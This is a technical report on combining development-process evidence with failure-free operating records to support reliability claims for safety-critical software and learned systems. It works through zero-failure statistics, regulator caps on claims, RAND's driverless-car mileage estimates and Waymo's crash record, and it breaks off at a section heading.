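# Combining process evidence with limited failure-free operation in reliability claims

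## What a reliability claim says and what evidence bears on it

A reliability claim is a statement about how rarely a system will fail in a particular use, such as that a reactor's shutdown system will fail to act no more than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers make such claims about railway signalling, aircraft controls and industrial plant, and regulators have to decide whether to believe them. Engineers can check a modest claim by running the system and counting failures. But some requirements are so strict that no practical amount of running could confirm them, even if the system never failed. Assessors then try to combine the operating record with process evidence, which concerns how the developers designed, built and checked the system. Engineers have argued for decades over how much process evidence adds. The question is harder for learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from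 training on data, because much of the accepted process evidence concerns design steps that training replaces.

### What the claim has to specify

Calling software "reliable" without saying more claims very little. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state which property they claim, what they assume about the system's surroundings, and how dependable the system is in that respect, preferably as a number. The assumptions matter as much as the number. The guidance software worked dependably in the Ariane 4 rocket, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, its assumptions about the flight no longer held and the rocket was lost.

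The number in a reliability claim usually takes one of two forms. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a system fails the next time it has to act. It suits equipment that stands idle until something else goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of operation, and it suits equipment in continuous control. Choosing the unit takes some judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may describe the risk better than a rate per hour.

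Either measure can be converted into the other if the frequency of demands is known. If a reactor needs its protection system once a year, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) means one failure to protect in 10,000 years on average, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour. Such a protection system is far easier to test than a control system with the same hourly failure rate, because testers can stage the demands one after another instead of waiting for them.

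### Two simple models of failure

Nearly all the mathematics of the subject rests on two models. For a system that responds to demands, the assessor assumes each demand fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n demands without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a system that operates continuously, the assessor assumes failures arrive at a constant rate λ, so the probability of running for a time t without a failure is e^(−λt) and the average time to the first failure is 1/λ. When p is small, the two models give nearly the same results, with np in place of λt.

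Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that software failure is uncertain because nobody knows which inputs will come next, or which of the untried ones would set off a fault. They accept that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. A pfd therefore depends on both the system and its operational profile, that is, the situations that arise in use and how often each arises.

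Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the models are unwarranted for most software. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows at the 65,536th run. It completes 65,535 runs without failure and then fails on the next, so its chance of failure is not constant across runs. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

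These examples count against careless use of the models more than against the models themselves, because in both the runs were not a random sample of the conditions of use. A tester who drew dates at random would pick the leap day about once in 1,461 draws, and the formula would describe that test correctly. But the tester has to know that the date or the counter matters, and assessors tend not to know about such hidden dependences. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is correspondingly strict. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, requires statistical tests to follow the operational profile and start from an identical system state each time, and allows inspectors to accept them only for systems that work on demand.

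### Confidence, and its two meanings

The pfd is a property of the system and its use, and nobody can observe it directly. Confidence is how sure the assessor is that the pfd is below a given bound. An assessor might be 95% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and more testing can raise that confidence without changing the pfd. A claim therefore needs both a bound and a confidence level. ONR expects 95 to 99% confidence in a claim for a safety system, but accepts 50%, a "best estimate", in models that add up risk across a whole plant.

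Statisticians attach two different meanings to the confidence percentage. Suppose a protection system passes 100 test demands without a failure. If its pfd were 0.03, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 0.048. A classical statistician therefore reports that the pfd is below 0.03 with 95% confidence. The 95% means that this method, used repeatedly, would give a false bound at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system has a pfd below 0.03.

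To get such a probability, the assessor needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd before seeing the test results. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing the results, by multiplying each prior probability by the chance of the observed results under that value and rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose the pfd is either 0.001 or 0.03, depending on whether the supplier's methods worked, and the assessor thinks the two equally likely. The chance of passing 100 demands without failure is 0.905 if the pfd is 0.001 and 0.048 if it is 0.03. After the system passes, the posterior probability that its pfd is 0.001 is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.048), or 95%. An assessor who gave the lower pfd a prior probability of only 10% would end with 68% on the same test results, although the classical statement would be the same for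 both assessors.

From here on, "confidence" has its Bayesian meaning, the probability an assessor gives to a claim being true, unless it is called "classical". Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, the next failure. In the example, the assessor who reached 95% confidence should put the chance of failure on the next demand at about 0.0024, and about 60% of that comes from the 5% doubt. Even a small doubt about whether a system is good can therefore raise its expected failure probability well above a good system's.

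The Bayesian method requires somebody to write down the prior and defend it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts from very strong beliefs. The strictest claims depend mostly on those strong beliefs, so it matters a great deal where they come from.

### Three kinds of evidence

Operating evidence, meaning what happened when the system ran in test or in service, is the most direct kind. It requires no theory of why the system works, but it applies only to the version that ran and the conditions it ran in.

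An assessor who uses process evidence treats the new system as one member of a population, such as the products of the same company or development method, and expects it to resemble the others. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the known products may be too few to characterise the population, or that the new product may differ from them in some respect that matters. Engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The National Research Council committee argued that manufacturers can judge unsampled bolts from sampled ones because the bolts are all the same, whereas software engineers rarely make the same thing twice. It concluded that good process correlates too weakly with good software to count as evidence of dependability, though it thought some appeal to process inevitable, if only to show that the software in use is the software that was tested.

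The third kind of evidence comes from examining the product itself without running it. Static analysis searches the source code for inconsistencies and dangerous constructions, and a formal proof establishes that a design or program has a stated property. Within its scope, a proof covers every input, which no amount of testing does. Littlewood and Strigini raised two difficulties with proofs. The first is that a proof can contain a mistake, and finding it does not show whether the true failure rate is high or low. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The second, which they thought more fundamental, is that a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world.

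ONR expects rigorous analysis of the source code for reactor protection systems of the highest class. Such analysis is much less informative for a learned system. The code that executes a neural network may be short and clean, but the behaviour in question comes from the trained parameters, which no programmer wrote.

An assessor who has both a good process record and a long failure-free test should be more confident than one who has only one of them. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in 1993 but said the increase in confidence would not be dramatic.

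### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known extreme requirement is in civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from a target of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing that target among 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each one. The aviation training company Sassofia (2024) adds that the number 100 was an arbitrary assumption, made because nobody could check the overall target until every system on the aircraft had been analysed numerically.

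Even if the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is arbitrary, the number of hours a fleet flies helps justify it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day for 30 years, accumulates some 100 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that a given catastrophic failure condition occurs at least once in that time is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 0.1, which is the figure Littlewood and Strigini give. If all 100 conditions were at their limit, the fleet could expect ten catastrophic failures. They found the requirement reasonable given this exposure, but considered it impossible to verify in advance for complex software, because a single copy would need more than 100,000 years to run for a billion hours.

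In this report, ultra-high reliability means a required failure rate too low for feasible testing to demonstrate, typically below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Software may be this reliable even if nobody can know it beforehand. In 2000 Littlewood and Strigini cited a tentative analysis of US aviation records that estimated rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for some avionics software, even though the systems had failed seriously enough to prompt official airworthiness directives. Such estimates are possible only after very long service.

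### How aviation and nuclear regulators responded

The aviation industry did not set a numerical reliability requirement for software. The 10⁻⁹ requirement, as Littlewood and Strigini quoted it in 1993, expressly excluded software faults. For these the industry relied on DO-178, a guidance document from the standards body RTCA, which prescribes good development practice and documentation, and more of both where a failure would be worse. Its drafters had looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining software errors and found none they could trust enough for certification. The current edition, DO-178C (2011), keeps that position. As Daniels and Tudor quote it, developing software to a given level implies no failure rate, and the available prediction methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". Outside aviation, by contrast, IEC 61508, the general standard for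 electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level.

Littlewood and Strigini object that if the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover every cause of catastrophe, so an aircraft with unquantified software has not been shown to meet it. They mention two reasonable arguments for declining to quantify software reliability, though neither persuades them. A figure that nobody can check may be more useful in later lawsuits than in protecting passengers, and certifiers had never quantified design faults in hardware either. Their objection is hard to answer if its premise is accepted. Good practice may well have delivered the required reliability, but DO-178 provides no way to find out whether it has.

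The British nuclear inspectorate accepts numerical reliability claims for software but limits them. A draft guide of 1991 told inspectors never to assume a probability of failure on demand (pfd) lower than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. The same limit appears in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and again in the 2023 issue, where ONR calls 10⁻⁴ the best that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Without a robust justification, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands. ONR leaves room for a lower pfd if software engineering advances, and in particular circumstances it tolerates a lower best estimate in a plant's overall risk model.

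A plant that requires more protection than the cap allows needs a second system. The Sizewell B power station required 10⁻⁷ per demand. The operator's case combined a computer-based primary system, at typically 10⁻³, with a secondary system at 10⁻⁴, and depended on the secondary being simple hardware. ONR considers it still an open question whether the figures for two complex computer systems may be multiplied in this way.

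ONR is rewriting the higher-level principles that this guide sits under. Its consultation paper (ONR, 2026) changes the term "computer-based safety systems" to "programmable safety systems", and ONR plans to publish the final text by the end of the year. The draft principle on these systems, in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, calls for good production and independent assessment but contains no numerical limit. The limit is in the 2023 guide, which is due for a major review in December 2026.

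Within the cap, ONR has inspectors judge whether the case is strong enough for the figure claimed. They weigh the quality of production and the independent checks, with statistical testing as support where appropriate. The guide contains no formula for how much a better process should change that figure.

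## Calculating what failure-free operation shows by itself

Although ONR's inspectors have no formula for process evidence, statisticians have a simple one for an operating record with no failures. The calculations below assume that test conditions matched real use and that the testers would have noticed any failure.

### The zero-failure rule

The earlier example, in which 100 failure-free demands supported a bound of 0.03, is one case of a general rule. An assessor can claim with 95% classical confidence that a system's pfd is below p once it has passed so many demands, n, that a system with a pfd of exactly p would have had only a 5% chance of doing so:

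(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so the assessor needs about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the assessor needs about 4.6/p, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. The same numbers apply to continuous operation, since e^(−λt) falls to about 0.05 when t reaches 3/λ.

| Bound on failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | One unit, running non-stop | 1,000 units | Failure-free hours for 99% |
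|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months | 4.6 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years | 460 million |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years | 4.6 billion |

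Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more testing, while tightening the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as much. The column for 1,000 units applies only if they are copies of one design and each runs under its own conditions, because 1,000 copies fed identical inputs provide no more evidence than one. Even a large fleet runs for too few hours to support the bounds at the bottom of the table. The 1,000 airliners in the earlier example accumulate 100 million hours in 30 years, which would support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if nothing went wrong, thirty times weaker than the requirement.

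A system also has to be much better than the bound, p, to have a fair chance of passing. A system whose true failure rate equals the bound passes a test at 95% confidence only 5% of the time. At half the bound it passes 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the bound, 74%. A tester who wants to tolerate one failure has to plan a longer test from the start, with a length of 4.7/p, or 6.3/p to tolerate two.

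### The chance of surviving as long again

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini used a four-step Bayesian calculation to derive the probability that the system will survive its next year, which the classical bound does not give.

They first represented the assessor's belief about the failure rate λ by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves determined by two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and its mean is *a*/*b*. It roughly describes the belief of someone who has seen *a* failures in *b* hours.

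The second step is to multiply the prior by the chance of t₀ hours of testing without a failure, which is e^(−λt₀). This gives λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+t₀)λ), another gamma distribution with b + t₀ in place of b. The expected failure rate drops from a/b to a/(b + t₀).

Next, they averaged the chance of surviving a further t hours, e^(−λt), over all the values λ might have. The result is

P(no failure in the next t hours) = [(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

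The last step is to choose a and b for an assessor with no prior knowledge. Setting both close to zero looks natural, since it corresponds to having seen nothing. But when the test produces no failures, the posterior then becomes proportional to 1/λ, whose total is infinite, and no prediction follows from it. Littlewood and Strigini instead gave every failure rate equal weight, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula reduces to

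P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, this assessor should expect an even chance of another 1,000 without failure, and one chance in eleven of another 10,000. To reach an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

This flat prior also reproduces the classical rule, because the posterior probability that λ exceeds 3/t₀ is e^(−3), or 5%. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior was rather unrealistic, since real assessors know something about how the developers built the system. They therefore asked what prior would give the system an even chance of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 failure-free hours. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 does so, but an assessor who held it would already have given the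 system a 45.8% chance before the test, which added only about four percentage points. If a = 0.5 and b is chosen to give the same even chance after the test, the chance before the test is 49.9%.

They slightly overstated the case when they concluded that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after so short a test must have believed in it at the start. With a = 0.1004 and b = 4.9, the same test raises the chance of a million hours (114 years) without a failure from 29% to 50%. But this assessor still needed a reason, before any testing, to put the chance as high as 29%.

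### Systems that can be tested faster than they run

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would wait for the first failure of a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. A system that just met this requirement would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. With one unit on test, the expected wait is 1,141,550 years. With 10 units it is 114,155 years, and they thought few budgets would cover more than ten such systems. Even with 10,000 units it is 114 years, and a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the rate.

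They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly on a test bench. A flight control system that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in a 10-hour mission, so the first failure would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs to appear. At a tenth of a second per test, that would take over a million years. For a system that receives only one input an hour, the time falls to 31.7 years at the same test speed. For one input a day it is 1.32 years, and for one a month it is 16 days.

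Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much. The application determines how often inputs arrive, and designers of slower systems tend to use the spare time for longer computations, which also lengthens each test. Testers also need a way to decide whether each output was correct. Their paper excludes systems slow enough to benefit, because engineers do not usually class them as real-time systems.

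But such systems do exist, including reactor protection systems. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that numbers are both useful and attainable in cases like this. They are useful in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to work out how component failures combine into a system failure. In his example, the system fails if a mechanical part C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Analysts who cannot quantify the software sometimes enter an implausibly low figure such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the part to improve. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, then A and B together fail at 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so that pair should be improved first. An estimate within a factor of ten would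 be enough to get that decision right.

Ashmore applied the zero-failure rule to a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence, which takes 4.61 million tests. His team's test rig ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, including checking each answer against a formal specification. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. In less than four hours, it could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Where the full set of inputs is too large, he suggested trying every input that ought to trigger a safety action.

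His argument holds for small programs that respond to separate demands. He conceded that for real-time software the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he called "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Trying every input is also infeasible for most learned systems, since even a 10 by 10 pixel greyscale image has about 10²⁴¹ possible values.

Fast testing changes which part of the case is weakest. At Ashmore's speed, the 4.6 billion tests for a pfd of 10⁻⁹ would take a little over five days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their 1993 paper, said that this pfd was required of the protection system for the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor. They accepted that cheap computers and emulators had made very long tests feasible, but said that confidence then depends on whether the test equipment and the method of checking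 answers can be trusted. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the checker cannot detect the relevant failures, then in that 1% of cases passing the tests is no evidence that those failures are absent, however many tests are run. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They said the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that assessors can collect about it.

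### Why finding and fixing faults does not escape the limit

Developers usually test a program, repair whatever fails and test it again, so the program improves over time. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that estimates the current failure rate by extrapolating from the lengths of successive runs between failures. This seems to offer a way around the zero-failure rule, because the estimate uses the whole history of repairs as well as the time since the last repair.

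These models work well for modest targets if the test inputs resemble real use, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini fitted a growth model to test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Total testing had grown nearly twelvefold, while reliability had improved less than fourfold. As a result, total testing rose from 22 times the average time to failure to 70 times.

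They attributed this to differences in how often faults cause failures. Developers usually find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 50 such faults would still fail about once a century, and testers would have almost no chance of finding most of them.

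Butler and Finelli estimated how long the process would take to reach ultra-high reliability. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers measured the failure probability per input of six programs as they removed each bug. For one program it fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data fairly well, with each repair removing about three-quarters of the remaining failure probability. The flight control requirement above corresponds to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, the developers would reach it after removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

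The exception for slow systems helps here too, but not enough. With one input a minute and tests run a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years. All these figures also assume that the line holds far beyond the measurements, across eleven powers of ten in the fast case, and nobody could check that assumption.

This is because testers must wait about 1/λ hours to find a fault that causes failures at rate λ. Finding the last fault that matters therefore takes about as long as showing that no such fault is left.

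Repairs can also reduce reliability, but most growth models assume that every fix works, or average out the ones that do not. In a safety-critical system, a bad fix could introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure from the fix. They also cited evidence that in some large, old systems a new fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An assessor who cannot rule out a bad fix has to rely mainly on the failure-free time since the last repair, so the zero-failure rule applies again.

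### The mileage RAND asked for

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US policy research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars, which depend heavily on learned components. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Much less driving is enough for less serious events. Police reports recorded 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

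The 275 million miles is a minimum, and it applies only if the assessor has no other evidence, since a favourable prior would lower it. Real fleets will have fatal crashes, which raise the requirement steeply. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a 20% lower death rate than people, 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance. Estimating the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by their hundred cars.

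*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepted this calculation but asked why Kalra and Paddock had assumed only a hundred cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair point about feasibility, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could show before release. A fleet of that size would already be in public use, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

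Another objection, made in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), is that RAND and others used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, where the calculation involves more than 40 deaths, but a great deal for a large one. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be enough, because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

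### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The human benchmark has changed since RAND's study. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, gives a US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate, the zero-failure requirement is 250 million miles, and Waymo's mileage exceeds that. At RAND's average speed, Waymo's mileage equals about 11 million hours of driving, which is between the rows for 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ in the table above.

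But the record includes at least one death. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) is a journalist's review of the reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one of them, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

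Whether this counts as a failure depends on the claim. In 48 of the 78 crashes another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and Understanding AI judged that Waymo could have prevented few of the 78. An assessor could therefore define a failure as a death that the car caused. But the human figure of 1.20 includes every death, regardless of blame, so an assessor who excludes the motorcyclist must adjust the human figure in the same way. If both figures include every death, the zero-failure rule no longer applies to Waymo.

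The table below compares the number of events on Waymo's miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The first three rows use the rates and reductions Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates, and the last row uses the national death rate.

| Event | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
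| Crash in which any airbag deployed | about 437 | about 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 |
| Death | about 3.3 | at least 1 |

The claim about injury crashes is well supported. The numbers are too large for chance to explain an 82% reduction, so only a serious error in the comparison could undermine it. Waymo's own staff made that comparison and restricted it to the same cities. They weighted the human figures towards the districts where the cars drive most, and raised them to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed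 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

The claim about serious injuries is also strong, although it depends on only three events. Even if the human benchmark were five times too high, the chance of seeing three or fewer events would be about 0.3%. Both claims are limited to the kind of driving in the record. The human benchmarks leave out freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The total also combines miles driven by many software versions, and those miles may not all count as evidence for the current version.

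Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. If the motorcyclist's was the only death, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.20. All three crashes in the third row of the table may have been fatal, and three deaths would be about what the national average predicts for human drivers over this distance. In January, Zipper (2026) took the sceptical side in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He was right about deaths, but the injury figures are hard to reconcile with his title.

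Even the comparison in the last row is rough. The national rate is the number of people killed per mile, whereas Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in a crash, and the two can differ a good deal. Waymo's staff illustrate the problem with the 5.9 million crashes that American police recorded in 2022, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is. A proper test would use the rate at which vehicles in the same cities are involved in fatal crashes.

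With the national rate as a stand-in, the zero-failure formula and its extensions give the mileage Waymo would need to show a lower death rate than human drivers. It would need 395 million miles with one death on its record and 525 million with two. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it could reach the first figure in early 2027 and the second later that year, if nobody else dies. If its death rate were only 20% lower than that of human drivers, the 11 billion miles that RAND asked for would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

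## Checking that the operating record is valid evidence

The zero-failure rule works only if the operating record meets four conditions. Past use must match future use, someone must have noticed every failure, the outcome of one run must not influence the next, and the log must be detailed enough for the claim. A record can show no failures and still break one of these conditions, so an assessor cannot tell from the total alone whether the rule applies.

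### An operating system offered as "proven in use"

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a request that assessors often receive. A client wants to run critical software on an existing real-time operating system and presents logs of about 10⁸ hours in which the relevant function never failed. The function has to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the second strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, which means a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The zero-failure rule requires 3 × 10⁷ hours for 95% confidence, so the client seems to have about three times the hours needed.

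IEC 61508 allows developers to reuse software not built to its rules if they can show that it is "proven in use". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) explained the main requirements in a 2005 text, which the automation company Omron reprints on its website. The earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. If they differ at all, analysis and testing must show that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level. The claimed failure rate also needs a sufficient statistical basis and adequate failure data.

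For reused software, the 2010 edition referred developers to a part of the standard that excludes software. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) supplied separate rules, but only for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so they do not cover the client's SIL 3 claim. The rules require a written description of the software and its previous use. According to the same document, hidden internal states can change what software does even when the recorded conditions are the same.

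The standard's own calculation is stricter than the client's. Annex D of Part 7, which is guidance and not a requirement, has a table of necessary hours, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, that gives 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 3 at 95% confidence. This is ten times the figure above because the table uses the strict end of the SIL 3 range, 10⁻⁸ per hour. The client has only a third of that number.

Ladkin and Littlewood object mainly to how a single run is defined. The only definition they find plausible is everything from start-up to shut-down, with all the inputs and their timing treated as one very long input. No such input is likely to occur twice, so the logs cover a tiny part of what could happen. They conclude that the formula would hold only if exactly the same inputs came up again. In a shorter version, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin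 called this use of the mathematics "close to infeasible", although Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems.

This asks for more than the statistics require, because a test does not have to include every future input as long as past and future runs are random draws from the same pattern of use. But the client would still have to show that the new application will use the operating system in the same way as the logged applications did. A count of failure-free hours does not show this, so Ladkin and Littlewood's doubts about the claim still stand.

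The issue persists. In 2025, Ladkin asked in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D* what it could mean to assess a general-purpose operating system to SIL 3 when the assessment named no safety function.

### Past use has to match future use

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two patterns of use be identical, and give an example of why "very similar" is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's records leave the mode out because it seems irrelevant to normal use. If the same combination occasionally occurs in the client's application, the software will fail each time, even though the two patterns of use differ in only one input.

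The cost of such a gap is easy to calculate. Suppose the record supports a bound p on the pfd for the kinds of demand it contains, and a fraction w of future demands are of a kind it lacks. In the worst case the system fails on all of those, so the bound becomes

(1 − w)p + w

A record of 300,000 failure-free demands supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence. If one future demand in 1,000 is of a kind absent from the record, the bound weakens to about 10⁻³. Separate tests of that kind of demand can lower it. If the software version or location changes, the record also no longer matches future operation, and it needs a further argument before it counts as evidence.

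An assessor can look for gaps by listing the situations expected in future use and checking how often each occurs in the log. This finds only the gaps that somebody thought to look for. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A record collected where GPS reception was good would have contained no sign of the dependence.

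The length of each run matters as well as the total operating time. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives a million hours of operation, but no evidence that any copy will survive a second hour. A program that slowly runs out of memory could pass such a test. The assessor should therefore ask for the longest uninterrupted runs in the record and compare their length with that of the planned runs.

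### Somebody has to have noticed the failures

The formulas require a count of every failure, but a log contains only those that somebody recorded. Harmless failures are especially easy to miss. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a sudden temperature rise in a chemical reactor, and the software fails to open the relief valve. No harm results because the reactor isn't hot, but the safety function has still failed, and it might fail the same way when the temperature really does rise. One failure can also hide another, for example if engineers blame a power cut for a shutdown that the software would have caused anyway.

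Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection. If the monitoring catches only a random fraction d of failures, n demands without a recorded failure support a bound of 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. Missing half the failures doubles the bound, which is tolerable. Monitoring that cannot detect some kind of failure at all, like the faulty checker in the earlier example, is much worse.

Repair reports, complaints or insurance claims can reveal poor detection if they mention events missing from the log. An assessor can also cause failures deliberately and count how many the log records. The *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) of the 61508 Association, an industry group, lists the minimum a user needs for a proven-in-use claim. The list includes a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of hours in use and firmware revisions, and proof that somebody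 reviews the data regularly.

Many reliability claims come with little evidence that the operating record is valid. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls reviewing a company's argument for the US nuclear regulator. The company said its software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Unless a log would have captured any failures, this shows only that nobody reported one.

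### Outcomes have to be independent

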